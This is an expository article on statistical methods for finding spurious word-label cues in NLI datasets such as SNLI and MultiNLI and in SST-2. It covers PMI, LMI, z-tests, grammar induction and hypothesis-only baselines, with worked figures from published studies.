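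Gururangan and colleagues dealt with this by adding 100 to the raw counts. If each combination of word and label gets the extra 100, every word starts with 300 added occurrences. A word that occurs five times in the data, always in contradictions, then has a smoothed share of 105/305, or 34%, which is close to no association. With the counts from Serrano and colleagues, "nobody" has a smoothed share of 2,468/2,681, or 92%.

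The right amount of smoothing depends on the size of the dataset. In the smaller count by Poliak and colleagues, "Nobody" occurs 52 times, and adding 100 to the count for each label would reduce the share of its most common label from 100% to 43%.

### Local mutual information

Another way to deal with rare words is to multiply by frequency. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, used local mutual information (LMI) to find give-away phrases in FEVER, a dataset of factual claims that evidence supports, refutes or leaves open:

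LMI(word, label) = p(word, label) × log [p(label | word) / p(label)]

The score multiplies a word's PMI with a label by the share of all the words in the dataset that are this word under this label, so a common word can score highly even with a weak association. This worked well on FEVER, where the top phrases for refuted claims included "did not", "yet to" and "refused to".

LMI worked less well on SNLI. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* ranks SNLI's word pairs by LMI, and the top pair for contradiction is "in the". The paper's log-frequency LMI replaces p(word, label) with the logarithm of count(word, label), which puts "nobody is" first. For neutral hypotheses, the top pair changes from "for a" to "tall human", and for entailment from "a man" to "a human".

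The table below compares the measures on five of the paper's word pairs for contradiction. The scores are approximate because they are calculated from the paper's rounded shares. The LMI column shows a count multiplied by the PMI. It omits the division by dataset size, which doesn't affect the order. The last column is the z-statistic, which the next part explains.

| Word pair | Occurrences | p(contradiction \| pair) | PMI | LMI | Log-frequency LMI | z |
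|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody has | 340 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 374 | 6.4 | 26 |
| nobody is | 1,784 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1,960 | 8.2 | 60 |
| is sleeping | 3,737 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 3,046 | 7.7 | 68 |
| is sitting | 8,039 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 2,708 | 4.8 | 49 |
| in the | 33,127 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 3,215 | 2.2 | 33 |

PMI doesn't distinguish "nobody has" from "nobody is", although one is five times as common as the other. LMI ranks "in the" first because the phrase occurs 33,127 times, despite its modest share of 42%. The z-statistic ranks "is sleeping" highly because it is both common and strongly associated with contradiction. None of these rankings is the correct one. Log-frequency LMI is useful for finding phrases that nearly determine the label, while LMI is better at showing where a weak association affects many examples.

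### The chi-squared test and the z-statistic

None of the measures so far can tell whether a word's association with a label might be due to chance. The chi-squared test does this by comparing a word's counts under all the labels with the counts expected if the word were unrelated to them:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

Nguyen (2023), in *Dissecting vocabulary biases datasets through statistical testing and automated data augmentation*, used a parser to find the main subject and verb of each SNLI hypothesis, then tested the five most common nouns and the five most common verbs. All ten had tiny p-values (the probability of a deviation at least this large if the word were unrelated to the label). When "sitting" was the main verb, 54.5% of the hypotheses were contradictions and 16.2% were neutral. When "man" was the subject, 35.1% were contradictions, close to the expected 33.4%,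 yet the p-value was about 6 in a billion, so a low p-value doesn't imply that a word is a useful cue.

The z-statistic tests one label at a time. It is the distance between the observed share *p* and the expected share *p*₀, in standard errors, where *n* is the number of occurrences:

z = (*p* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*)

For SNLI, *p*₀ is 1/3. The two tests are nearly interchangeable when there are only two labels, because χ² is then the square of z, but they can give different results with three. A word that never occurs in neutral hypotheses and is split evenly between the other two labels has a 50% share for each, so neither z-score is significant until the word is fairly common. At the strict significance level that Gardner and colleagues used for SNLI, the chi-squared test would detect this word after about 60 occurrences, while a z-test for unusually high shares only would require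 197.

Gardner and colleagues chose the z-statistic because it combines two things in one number: how often a word appears and what share of its occurrences have a given label. A few of the give-away words that Poliak and colleagues found in SNLI illustrate this.

| Word | Label | p(label \| word) | Occurrences | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sleeping | contradiction | 0.88 | 108 | 12.0 |
| Nobody | contradiction | 1.00 | 52 | 10.2 |
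| tall | neutral | 0.93 | 44 | 8.4 |
| instrument | entailment | 0.90 | 20 | 5.4 |
| birthday | neutral | 0.85 | 20 | 4.9 |
| least | entailment | 0.90 | 10 | 3.8 |
| opposing | entailment | 1.00 | 5 | 3.2 |

For "Nobody", the observed share is 1 and the standard error is √((1/3 × 2/3)/52), or about 0.065. The difference of 0.667 is therefore about 10.2 standard errors. "Opposing" has the same share, but with five occurrences its standard error is 0.211, so z is only 3.2. "Sleeping" has the lowest share of the three but the highest z, because it occurs most often.

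The counts are small, apparently because they come from one of SNLI's 10,000-pair splits. At the rate Serrano and colleagues found in the training set, a split of that size would have about 43 pairs with "nobody", close to the 52 here. With their counts from the full training set, z for "nobody" is about 68.

### The frequency plot and its curve

A high z-score is more impressive for one word chosen in advance than for the best of thousands. Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words. At the common significance level of 1%, chance alone would flag about 280 of them. They used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of tests. This gives 0.01/28,000, or about 0.00000036, and a word needs a z of about 4.96 to pass. (Treating each of the three labels as a separate test would raise this only to about 5.2.)

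Solving the formula for *p* gives the share that a word must exceed at each frequency:

*p* = 1/3 + 4.96 × √((1/3 × 2/3)/*n*) ≈ 1/3 + 2.34/√*n*

| Occurrences, *n* | Share needed |
|---|---|
| 13 | 98% |
| 25 | 80% |
| 100 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 41% |
| 10,000 | 36% |
| 100,000 | 34% |

Gardner and colleagues plot each word as a point, with its frequency on the horizontal axis and the share of its examples that have a given label on the vertical axis. A significance curve starts near the top left and falls towards one third as words become more common. Words above the curve are associated with the label too strongly for chance to be a likely explanation. A PMI threshold would be a horizontal line on the same plot, so it would include some rare words below the curve and miss many common words above it.

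All ten of Poliak and colleagues' contradiction words meet this standard, compared with three of their ten neutral words and one of their ten entailment words. "Birthday" and "trip" narrowly miss it. The standard is slightly too strict here, since a 10,000-pair split has a smaller vocabulary than the full corpus and so needs a less severe correction.

### Why "for" and "to" pass

"For" and "to" have the highest z-scores for the neutral label in Gardner and colleagues' analysis, though neither looks like a clue to the label. "There" has the highest for entailment, and "near" comes fifth. They describe many of the high-scoring words as very common words that appear with a given label only slightly more or less than one third of the time. For a word that occurs 10,000 times, a deviation of 2.4 percentage points is enough to produce a high z-score.

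The word-pair counts in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* help explain the result. "For a" occurs 7,685 times, 68% of them in neutral hypotheses. "For the" occurs 4,648 times (69%) and "for his" 1,764 times (83%). Together, these pairs contain 14,097 uses of "for", about 70% of them in neutral hypotheses, which gives a z of about 93. "Trying to" (72%), "going to" (77%) and "to get" (74%) also occur mostly in neutral hypotheses. This fits the workers' habit of adding a purpose to neutral hypotheses, since English usually expresses purpose with "for" or "to".

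Single-word counts can't separate the effect of "for" from that of the words around it. "Waiting for" occurs 2,994 times and is 75% neutral, so the same hypotheses add to the neutral counts of both "waiting" and "for". One alternative is to fit a simple classifier and examine the weight it gives each word, as *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* does for film reviews. Each weight reflects what a word adds given the other words in the sentence. However, if two words nearly always occur together, the classifier has little basis for separating their effects.

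Passing the test shows only that a word and a label are associated. Whether the association is spurious is a separate question.

### Where the test can mislead

The z-test treats the share as normally distributed, which is a poor approximation for rare words. If a word is unrelated to the label, the exact probability that all five of its occurrences are in entailments is (1/3)⁵, or about 0.4%. The normal approximation for "opposing" gives about 0.08%, which overstates the evidence fivefold. Among 1,000 unrelated words with five occurrences each, about 12 would have all five under a single label. An exact binomial test avoids the approximation and takes little extra computing time. Under it, a word that occurs only in contradictions needs 14 occurrences to pass the SNLI cutoff, compared with 13 under the z-test. Neither test can flag a rarer word at this cutoff, even if the word is a real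 cue.

For very common words, even trivial differences are statistically significant. "Man is" occurs 56,721 times in SNLI, and 36% of those occurrences are in contradictions. Its z is about 13, far above the cutoff, but a classifier that guessed "contradiction" whenever it saw the pair would be right less than three percentage points more often than chance. A useful list of cues therefore needs a minimum share of occurrences with one label as well as a minimum z.

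Dataset size also affects how many words pass the cutoff. Gardner and colleagues repeated their analysis on a random 24% of SNLI's training set and found far fewer significant words. Sampling at that rate doesn't change the expected shares, but it roughly halves z, so a word with a z of 10 in the full set would drop just below the cutoff. Comparing the number of significant words in two datasets of different sizes therefore doesn't show which has the stronger cues.

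Finally, the test wrongly assumes that occurrences in SNLI are independent. If a premise is about a dog, all three of its hypotheses may well mention a dog, one under each label. This makes the shares more even than chance would, so the test becomes too conservative. The opposite happens if a worker writes "The man is sleeping" for dozens of captions, because the test counts one person's habit as dozens of independent observations. Counting premise words makes the first problem much worse. In the earlier "sleeping" example, adding the premises reduces z from 10.7 to 5.4, even though the cue in the hypotheses is unchanged. A partial remedy is to resample whole premises, or all of one writer's examples together, when estimating how much a share could vary by chance.

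It also helps to check the top words on data that wasn't used to choose them. Schuster and colleagues took the ten word pairs most associated with refuted claims in FEVER's training set and looked them up in the development set. Of the claims containing "did not", 83% were labelled refuted in the training set and 90% in the development set. For "does not", the share fell from 78% to 68%, and it stayed at 65% or above for all ten pairs. If the associations had arisen by chance, the shares would have fallen back towards the average. However, this check can't rule out a cause common to both sets, such as giving every annotator the same instructions.

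### Adapting the test to SST-2

SST-2 has a single text field and two labels, which makes counting easier. The expected share of a word's examples with a given label should be that label's share of the whole dataset, not 50%. About 52% of the 6,920 training sentences are positive, as are about 56% of the training examples in GLUE's version, which include phrases. Suppose a word appears in 10,000 examples in GLUE's version and 56% of them are positive. The word carries no information about the label, but testing it against 50% gives a z-score of 12.

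Fang, Do and colleagues (2023), in *CKBP v2*, made this adjustment for a dataset of statements that experts had judged plausible or implausible. Only about 22% were plausible, so they set *p*₀ to each label's share of the dataset. They also ignored words that occurred fewer than 20 times. The test flagged 83 of 3,852 words.

When labels are unequally common, cues for the more common label are harder to detect. For a word that occurs with only one label, the formula simplifies to z = √(*n*(1 − *p*₀)/*p*₀). In Fang and colleagues' data, a word found only in plausible statements would have needed six occurrences to be flagged, ignoring their minimum of 20, while a word found only in implausible ones would have needed about 75. The imbalance in SST-2 is milder. At a cutoff of 5 and with GLUE's label shares, a word found only in negative examples needs 20 occurrences, and one found only in positive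 examples needs 32.

Nested phrases are a bigger problem. If a reviewer writes "It's a dull film", the training set could contain "dull", "dull film", "a dull film" and the whole sentence, all labeled negative. "Dull" would then be counted four times, although the reviewer chose the word only once.

If every use of a word appears *m* times with the same label, the share stays the same but *n* is *m* times too large, so z is √*m* times too large. Suppose reviewers used a word 30 times, and 70% of those uses are in negative text, while 44% of all examples are negative. The correct z is about 2.9. If each use appears in eight phrases, *n* becomes 240 and z rises to 8.1, which would pass any of the cutoffs above.

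That is the worst case, because the phrases don't always have the same label, as with "funny" and "not funny". If ρ is the correlation between the labels of phrases that contain the same use of the word, z is too large by a factor of √(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ). With eight phrases and a ρ of 0.5, the factor is about 2.1 instead of 2.8.

Eight phrases per use is not extreme, because the treebank's parse trees repeatedly divide phrases in two, so each token belongs to several nested phrases. Even the most balanced tree possible for a sentence of average length (19 tokens) places a token in more than five phrases on average, including the token itself and the full sentence. Real sentences produce less balanced trees, which raises the number, but removing neutral phrases lowers it.

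The simplest solution is to count only the 6,920 whole sentences, with each word counted once per sentence. This leaves fewer occurrences of each word. A word that appears in 1% of sentences is counted about 69 times. The 872 development sentences are too few for most purposes, since the same word would appear in about nine of them. Even if all nine were positive, z would be only about 3.

Sentence counts measure how reviewers' words relate to the opinion of the full sentence, while phrase counts describe the data that a model trained on GLUE's version learns from, including ratings of single words. To keep the phrases without overstating the evidence, one can calculate each word's share from all of them but resample whole sentences to estimate the standard error. This requires the original treebank, because GLUE's files don't record which sentence a phrase came from. Single-word examples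 are best left out, since they don't reflect how reviewers used the word.

Grouping similar words can make up for small counts. *UNMASK*'s rules for SST-2, for example, treat "horrifying", "awful", "horrible", "terrible", "offensive" and "awfulness" as one negative cue. But groups can overlap. "Great" is in three of the paper's positive groups, so those groups count some of the same sentences and are not independent findings.

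### How many examples contain a strong cue

Poliak and colleagues used a coverage curve to measure how much of a dataset label-correlated words affect, which a list of the words doesn't show. For each threshold *x* between 0 and 1, they counted the hypotheses containing at least one word whose p(label | word) is *x* or more for some label. The count includes every hypothesis at *x* = 0 and only those with a word that occurs under a single label at *x* = 1.

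For SNLI, the curve falls gradually from a threshold of about one third, which means that many hypotheses contain a word with at least a moderately high share. For DPR, a two-label dataset in which the task is to work out what a pronoun refers to, the curve drops sharply just above 0.5, indicating that few sentences contain a strong cue. A hypothesis-only classifier did no better on DPR than always choosing the more common label.

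Rare words inflate the right-hand end of the curve. A hypothesis with a word found nowhere else in the data counts as covered at a threshold of 1, even though that word is useless for predicting new examples. Calculating the shares on the training set and the coverage on the test set, and leaving out words with only a few training occurrences, removes this problem. Coverage also doesn't measure accuracy, because a hypothesis can contain one word associated with neutral and another associated with contradiction.

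### Phrases and pairs of words

The same test works for any feature that an example either has or lacks, but someone has to think of the feature first. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) applies z-statistics to word pairs, hypothesis length, the ratio of hypothesis length to premise length, the overlap between the two sentences, and the predictions of a hypothesis-only classifier.

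Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022), in *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, looked for longer patterns automatically. Their program learned a grammar from the dataset, which is a set of rules for building sentences out of smaller parts. For SNLI they used a synchronous grammar, which builds the premise and the hypothesis together from a single tree. Each leaf of the tree pairs a premise word with a hypothesis word, such as "man" with "woman", or pairs a word with nothing if it was added or removed.

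The program learned the grammar from about 65,000 SNLI training pairs without seeing their labels. It then found the most probable tree for each pair and collected all the complete branches, from single word pairs up to long phrases. Only then did it use the labels, scoring each branch by its mutual information with them:

I(*Z*; *Y*) = Σ p(*y*, *z*) × log [p(*y*, *z*) / (p(*y*) p(*z*))]

Here *Z* is 1 if the branch is present and 0 if it is absent, *Y* is the label, and the sum covers every combination of the two. PMI measures one combination, while mutual information averages over all of them, so rare patterns have low mutual information. Finally, Friedman and colleagues grouped high-scoring branches that had the same phrase type in the grammar and the same most common label.

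| Pattern in SNLI | Example (premise → hypothesis) | Most common label | Occurrences | Share with that label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite verb | standing → sitting | contradiction | 695 | 92.6% |
| Opposite subject | man → woman | contradiction | 1,235 | 91.1% |
| Added adjective | (nothing) → tall | neutral | 1,945 | 72.1% |
| Same verb | walking → walking | entailment | 1,326 | 68.4% |
| Added function word | (nothing) → for | neutral | 14,478 | 50.5% |
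| More general subject | a man → a person | entailment | 9,009 | 45.7% |

A count of hypothesis words misses some of these cues. "Woman" is only weakly associated with contradiction, but when the hypothesis replaces the premise's "man" with "woman", the label is contradiction about nine times out of ten. The table again shows that z should not be the only guide. The opposite-subject pattern and the added function words both have a z of about 43 or 44, although the first nearly determines the label and the second is right only half the time.

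To see what the alignment contributes, Friedman and colleagues compared their patterns with simpler versions. In one pattern, "human" replaces "man" as the subject. Its first simpler version matched any pair with "man" in the premise and "human" in the hypothesis, and its second matched any hypothesis containing "human". The simpler versions matched more examples but predicted the label less well. Without alignment, the pattern would also match the hypothesis "A man is feeding a human", where "human" doesn't replace "man".

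For single texts, such as film reviews, an ordinary grammar is enough. In IMDB, a dataset of longer reviews, Friedman and colleagues found that numerical scores such as "8 / 10" almost determine the label, as one would expect, and that 77% of mentions of a length of time, such as "90 minutes", occur in negative reviews. One group of names associated with negative reviews includes Steven Seagal, whose surname was also a negative cue in the Pang and Lee reviews behind SST. The grammar grouped the names and the lengths of time into separate categories that no one had defined in advance.

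The main practical limit is computing time, which for sentence pairs grows with the cube of each sentence's length. Doubling the length of both sentences makes the analysis take 64 times as long. Friedman and colleagues therefore used only pairs whose lengths multiply to less than 225, which covers about 80% of SNLI. The method also assumes that one tree can describe both sentences. This is reasonable for SNLI, where many hypotheses are edited versions of the caption, but less so for datasets whose paired sentences have very different structures.

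## Scoring a classifier that sees only part of the input

Word counts reveal individual cues, but they don't show how many labels all the cues could predict together. To measure that, researchers train a classifier on only part of each example. For NLI, they usually remove the premise. A hypothesis alone shouldn't reveal whether it follows from a missing premise, so accuracy well above chance means that something in the hypotheses predicts the labels.

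### Running the test

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the procedure in four steps:

1. Decide which part of the input to keep.
2. Cut every training and test example down to that part.
3. Train a new classifier on the shortened training set.
4. Score it on the shortened test set.

*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) explains why the results are hard to interpret when a trained NLI model is tested with the premise left blank. The model's training data always included a premise, so its answers might reflect the unfamiliar input rather than cues in the hypothesis.

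The classifier's accuracy is compared with the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always choosing the most common label. Accuracy estimates are less precise on small test sets. At an accuracy of 67%, the standard error is about half a percentage point with 10,000 examples and 1.5 points with 1,000.

The test is also worth running with only the premise. A classifier should then score about a third on SNLI, because each premise comes with one hypothesis for each of the three labels. A score well above that would suggest a mistake in splitting or filtering the data.

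### Results on SNLI and MultiNLI

Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and adjacent word pairs. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test set correctly from the hypotheses alone, against a majority baseline of 34.3%. On MultiNLI, it scored 53.9% on the test set with the same genres as the training data and 52.3% on the test set with new genres, against majority baselines of about 35%. The small difference between these two scores suggests that most of MultiNLI's cues don't depend on the subject matter.

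Other researchers have repeated the test on SNLI with neural networks. Poliak and colleagues adapted InferSent, a network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. Feng and colleagues used BERT. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) used RoBERTa, which is similar to BERT but has improved training. In December 2025, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* added a comparison with ELECTRA-small, a smaller network.

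| Classifier | Source | Hypothesis only | Both sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | Gururangan and colleagues | 67.0% | – |
| InferSent | Poliak and colleagues | 69.0% | – |
| BERT | Feng and colleagues | 70.1% | 88.3% |
| RoBERTa | Srikanth and Rudinger | 70% | 91% |
| ELECTRA-small | *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* | 61.6% | 89.4% |

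ELECTRA-small has the lowest hypothesis-only score, although it does slightly better than BERT with both sentences. A hypothesis-only score is therefore a lower bound on how well the label can be predicted from the hypothesis, since another classifier might do better. The BERT classifier that Proebsting and Poliak trained on a sample of SNLI reached 72%. Anyone testing a new dataset should try several classifiers and report the best result.

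The ELECTRA paper argues that 61.6% should replace 33.3% as the score for an NLI model to beat. That is a sensible baseline, but it doesn't mean that 61.6 points of the full model's 89.4% come from cues and the other 27.8 from inference, because a model that compared the two sentences properly would also get most of the cue-bearing examples right. The gap does show that the full model uses the premise for something, since no classifier without the premise gets much above 70%.

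The MultiNLI result has hardly changed in eight years. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) trained a logistic regression on the hypotheses alone, with a weight for each word and word pair. It scored 54.3%. The same method scored 42% to 43% on the three parts of ANLI, a dataset whose annotators had to write hypotheses that fooled a strong model. The MultiNLI classifier scored 65.5% on new hypotheses that language models wrote in MultiNLI's style, and 41.9% when the models were told to avoid the best-known cues.

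### Ten datasets compared

Poliak and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets. Besides the elicited and judged kinds, they included three *recast* datasets, built by automatically converting examples from other language tasks into NLI pairs. The scores below are for the test sets, except for MultiNLI, where they are for the development set whose genres also appear in the training data.

| How it was made | Dataset | Hypothesis only | Majority baseline | Gain in points |
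|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicited | SNLI | 69.0% | 34.3% | 34.7 |
| Elicited | MultiNLI | 55.5% | 35.5% | 20.1 |
| Judged | SciTail | 66.6% | 60.0% | 6.5 |
| Judged | JOCI | 62.6% | 57.3% | 5.4 |
| Judged | ADD-1 | 85.3% | 85.3% | 0 |
| Judged | SICK | 56.9% | 56.9% | 0 |
| Judged | MPE | 42.4% | 42.4% | 0 |
| Recast | SPR | 86.6% | 65.4% | 21.1 |
| Recast | FN+ | 61.1% | 57.5% | 3.6 |
| Recast | DPR | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |

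The judged datasets do best, but Poliak and colleagues see no general trend by method of construction. SPR is the main reason to be cautious about inferring one. On SPR, the hypothesis-only classifier removes 61% of the majority baseline's errors, compared with 53% on SNLI, and it beat the best published result for a model given both sentences.

SPR's hypotheses come from templates, such as "Experts were sentient" followed by an event. A classifier can label this hypothesis correctly by learning that people such as experts are sentient and things such as campaigns are not. Poliak and colleagues distinguish such knowledge about the world from statistical accidents of the dataset. Using it may be a legitimate part of understanding language, even though it bypasses the premise. Researchers therefore need to explain a high hypothesis-only score before calling it an artifact.

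FN+ has a different problem, because a program made its hypotheses by replacing words with supposed paraphrases. Bad replacements often made a hypothesis both false and ungrammatical. Poliak and colleagues checked 200 hypotheses by hand. Of those the classifier had correctly labelled as entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it had correctly labelled as not entailed. FN+ has few common words with a high p(label | word), so a word count would probably have missed this pattern. The hypothesis-only test can detect such patterns without anyone specifying them in advance.

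### How weak cues combine

The words most strongly correlated with a label in SNLI are each too rare to explain a score of 67%. Gururangan and colleagues found "sleeping" in only 3.2% of contradictions, or about 1% of all hypotheses. If 84% of its uses are in contradictions, a classifier that predicts contradiction when it finds "sleeping" and otherwise guesses at random gains only about 0.6 percentage points over chance. Raising accuracy from a third to two thirds would take around 50 such words, all in different hypotheses.

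Weaker words are much more common, and several can occur in the same hypothesis. Suppose that all three labels are equally common, and that the words in a hypothesis are independent of one another once the label is known. The probability of each label is then proportional to the product of its shares for the individual words:

p(label | word₁, word₂, word₃) ∝ p(label | word₁) × p(label | word₂) × p(label | word₃)

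Suppose three words each have a share of 0.5 for neutral and 0.25 for each of the other two labels. Multiplying the shares gives 0.5³ = 0.125 for neutral and 0.25³ = 0.0156 for each of the others. Dividing 0.125 by the total of 0.156 gives 0.8, so predicting neutral from all three words is correct 80% of the time, compared with 50% from any one of them.

| Number of such words | Probability of the favoured label |
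|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 80% |
| 4 | 89% |
| 5 | 94% |

Cues this strong are not hard to find. The added function words, such as "for", in Friedman and colleagues' analysis are about as strong.

Cues can also conflict. If two of the three words favour contradiction and the third favours neutral, the probability of contradiction is only 57%. Real words are also not independent. In a phrase such as "waiting for", the second word adds little information to the first, but the formula counts both in full. If two words with a share of 0.5 always occurred together, the correct probability would still be 50%, but the formula would give 67%.

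The evidence is stronger for contradiction than for neutral or entailment. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists the words that a hypothesis-only model relied on most in SNLI. The model's average confidence was 0.84 for the contradiction cues, which included "not" and "nobody", compared with 0.62 for the neutral cues and 0.58 for the entailment cues.

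### Hard and easy subsets

Gururangan and colleagues also used their fastText classifier to split each test set into an easy subset of examples it labelled correctly and a hard subset of the rest. They then trained three of the best NLI models of the time on the ordinary training data with both sentences: the Decomposable Attention Model (DAM), the Enhanced Sequential Inference Model (ESIM) and the Densely Interactive Inference Network (DIIN).

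| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI, all | MultiNLI, easy | MultiNLI, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

The MultiNLI scores are for the familiar genres. A model's overall score should be the average of its two subset scores, weighted by size. FastText classified 67% of SNLI correctly, so for DAM the weighted average is 0.67 × 92.4 + 0.33 × 69.4 = 84.8, which matches the reported 84.7 apart from rounding. For DIIN it is 86.6, closer to the 86.5 in the paper than to the 86.8 on Gururangan and colleagues' poster.

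The easy subset contains 67% of the examples, so even a model that ignored the cues would get most of its correct answers there. DAM gets 73% of its correct answers from that subset. The paper concludes that the models rely heavily on cues partly because most of their correct answers are easy examples. The 23-point gap between DAM's accuracy on the easy and hard subsets is better evidence of cue use, but it probably exaggerates the effect.

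The hard subset contains only examples that the hypothesis-only fastText classifier got wrong, so it isn't a neutral sample. The classifier scores 0% on it by definition, while guessing would score a third. The selection also changes how words correlate with labels. In the full data, a hypothesis with "nobody" is nearly always a contradiction. If fastText labels every such hypothesis a contradiction, all the real contradictions go into the easy subset and only the rare exceptions go into the hard one. Within the hard subset, "nobody" then indicates that the label is not contradiction. A model that relies on such words only when it is otherwise unsure therefore scores lower on the hard subset than it would on data where those words were equally common under every label.

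The easy subset also includes examples that fastText got right by luck. As a rough model, suppose that a cue settles the label for a share *s* of the examples and that the classifier guesses on the rest. Then *s* + (1 − *s*)/3 = 0.67, so *s* is about 0.5. Under this model, cues settle the label for about half of SNLI's test set, and about a quarter of the easy subset is there by luck.

Newer models have a smaller gap between easy and hard hypotheses. Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025) scored two models on 276 easy and 285 hard SNLI hypotheses in *Don't Learn, Ground*. A RoBERTa model trained for NLI got 98.9% of the easy ones and 83.1% of the hard ones right. GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model from 2024, got 96.3% and 85.6%. The standard error on the hard sample is about two percentage points, so the difference between the two models there could be due to chance. GPT-4o did worst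 on hard neutral hypotheses, getting 74.3% right.

Ignatev and colleagues also tried a crude method that uses only word overlap. Of the three hypotheses for each premise, it labels the one most similar in wording to the premise an entailment, the least similar a contradiction, and the third neutral. Its accuracy was 39.1% on the easy sample and 44.6% on the hard one. They suggest that the hard subset has fewer hypothesis cues but more overlap cues. This is plausible, because an entailment copied from the premise may contain none of the general words that fastText associates with entailment. But the difference in accuracy is only about 1.3 standard errors, so it is weak evidence.

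Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used their logistic regression to make a new split of MultiNLI into easy and hard examples. They prompted OLMo 3 32B, an open language model, without training it on the task. After a correction for any general preference for one answer, it scored 93.6% on the easy examples and 87.4% on the hard ones. The gap is about 6 points, compared with almost 30 for DAM in 2018, although the two splits contain different examples.

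Scores on a hard subset are comparable only if they come from the same split. The Stanford NLP Group hosts the original SNLI hard subset as snli_1.0_test_hard.jsonl.

### Baselines for SST-2

SST-2 has no second sentence to hide, but a tester can remove other information, such as word order. A bag-of-words classifier learns only from which words occur in a text. *Language Representation Models for Fine-Grained Sentiment Classification* (2020) reports an accuracy of about 80% for the best such models of 2013 on the two-class version of SST, compared with 85.4% for Socher and colleagues' tree model. RoBERTa gets about 94.5%. Guessing would get about 50%, so the bag-of-words models cover roughly two thirds of the gap between guessing and RoBERTa. The comparison is approximate because the 2013 scores are for the test set and RoBERTa's is for the development set.

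Another option is to remove one kind of word. Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2022), in *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?*, deleted every noun or every verb from SST-2. When they deleted the words from both the training and development data, they ran the same kind of test as a hypothesis-only test, training a new RoBERTa model on incomplete text.

| Words removed | Removed after training only | Removed from both |
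|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| Verbs | 89.3% | 89.6% |
| Nouns | 87.3% | 88.8% |

Deleting the adjectives from both sets lowered accuracy by 7.1 points, more than deleting the nouns did. The original model still classified 672 of the 872 development sentences (77%) correctly when both nouns and adjectives were removed from them. Reviews often contain several words that indicate the same sentiment, so some remain when others are deleted. For example, one review in the dataset begins "An unclassifiably awful study" and still contains "unclassifiably awful" after its nouns are deleted.

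*Out of Order* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2020) kept all the words but shuffled them. It used sentences that BERT, RoBERTa and the related model ALBERT had classified correctly, half of them positive and half negative. The models' predictions were still correct for 84.0% of sentences when all the words were shuffled, 90.6% when groups of three words stayed together, and 97.8% when only two nouns were swapped.

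Pham and colleagues measured the 84% only on sentences that RoBERTa had originally classified correctly, so it is not an ordinary accuracy score. RoBERTa classified 94.5% of the full development set correctly, and 84.3% of its correct predictions stayed correct after the words were shuffled, so it was right both times on about 80% of the set. Some sentences it originally got wrong would become right by chance, so its accuracy on shuffled text should be between 80% and 85%, about the same as the 2013 models that ignored word order.

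Pham and colleagues argue that a system that truly understood language would do no better than chance on shuffled sentences if forced to answer. That seems too strict for film reviews. Most readers would still call one of their shuffled examples, "the film thrilling performances are 's", positive. But the result shows that SST-2 seldom requires a classifier to know which words go together.

In a further experiment that supports this, Pham and colleagues trained RoBERTa to detect sentences with two swapped words before training it on SST-2. The new model was more sensitive to word order, and only 77.0% of its correct predictions stayed the same when the words were shuffled. Its average accuracy on normal SST-2 sentences was 94.2%, slightly below the original model's 94.5%, but results improved slightly on the five other tasks they tried.

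Their claim that a single word is enough to predict the label of at least 60% of the development set is less secure. They took the sentences that RoBERTa got right in all five shuffles, about 65% of the set, and used LIME to find the word that contributed most to each prediction. About 57% of these words were in a dictionary of positive and negative words. The label matched the word's sentiment for all of the positive words and 94.4% of the negative ones. However, these sentences make up only about 37% of the development set (57% of 65%), so the 60% figure assumes that words outside the dictionary are just as reliable. The agreement also results partly from how they chose the words, since they picked each one for its support of a prediction they already knew was correct.

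A high bag-of-words score on SST-2 is weaker evidence of artifacts than a high hypothesis-only score on SNLI. NLI is about the relation between two sentences, so removing one of them should make the task impossible, whereas sentiment is often clear from the words alone.

### What a low score leaves open

A low score means only that one classifier found no useful pattern in one part of the input. Feng and colleagues built artificial versions of SNLI to show what this can miss. In one, they added a code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis, and the combination determined the label:

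| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| Premise has C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| Premise has E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word appears equally often with all three labels, so it doesn't by itself help a hypothesis-only or premise-only classifier. A classifier that sees both sentences could get every example right by learning the label for each of the nine combinations of code words, without understanding anything else.

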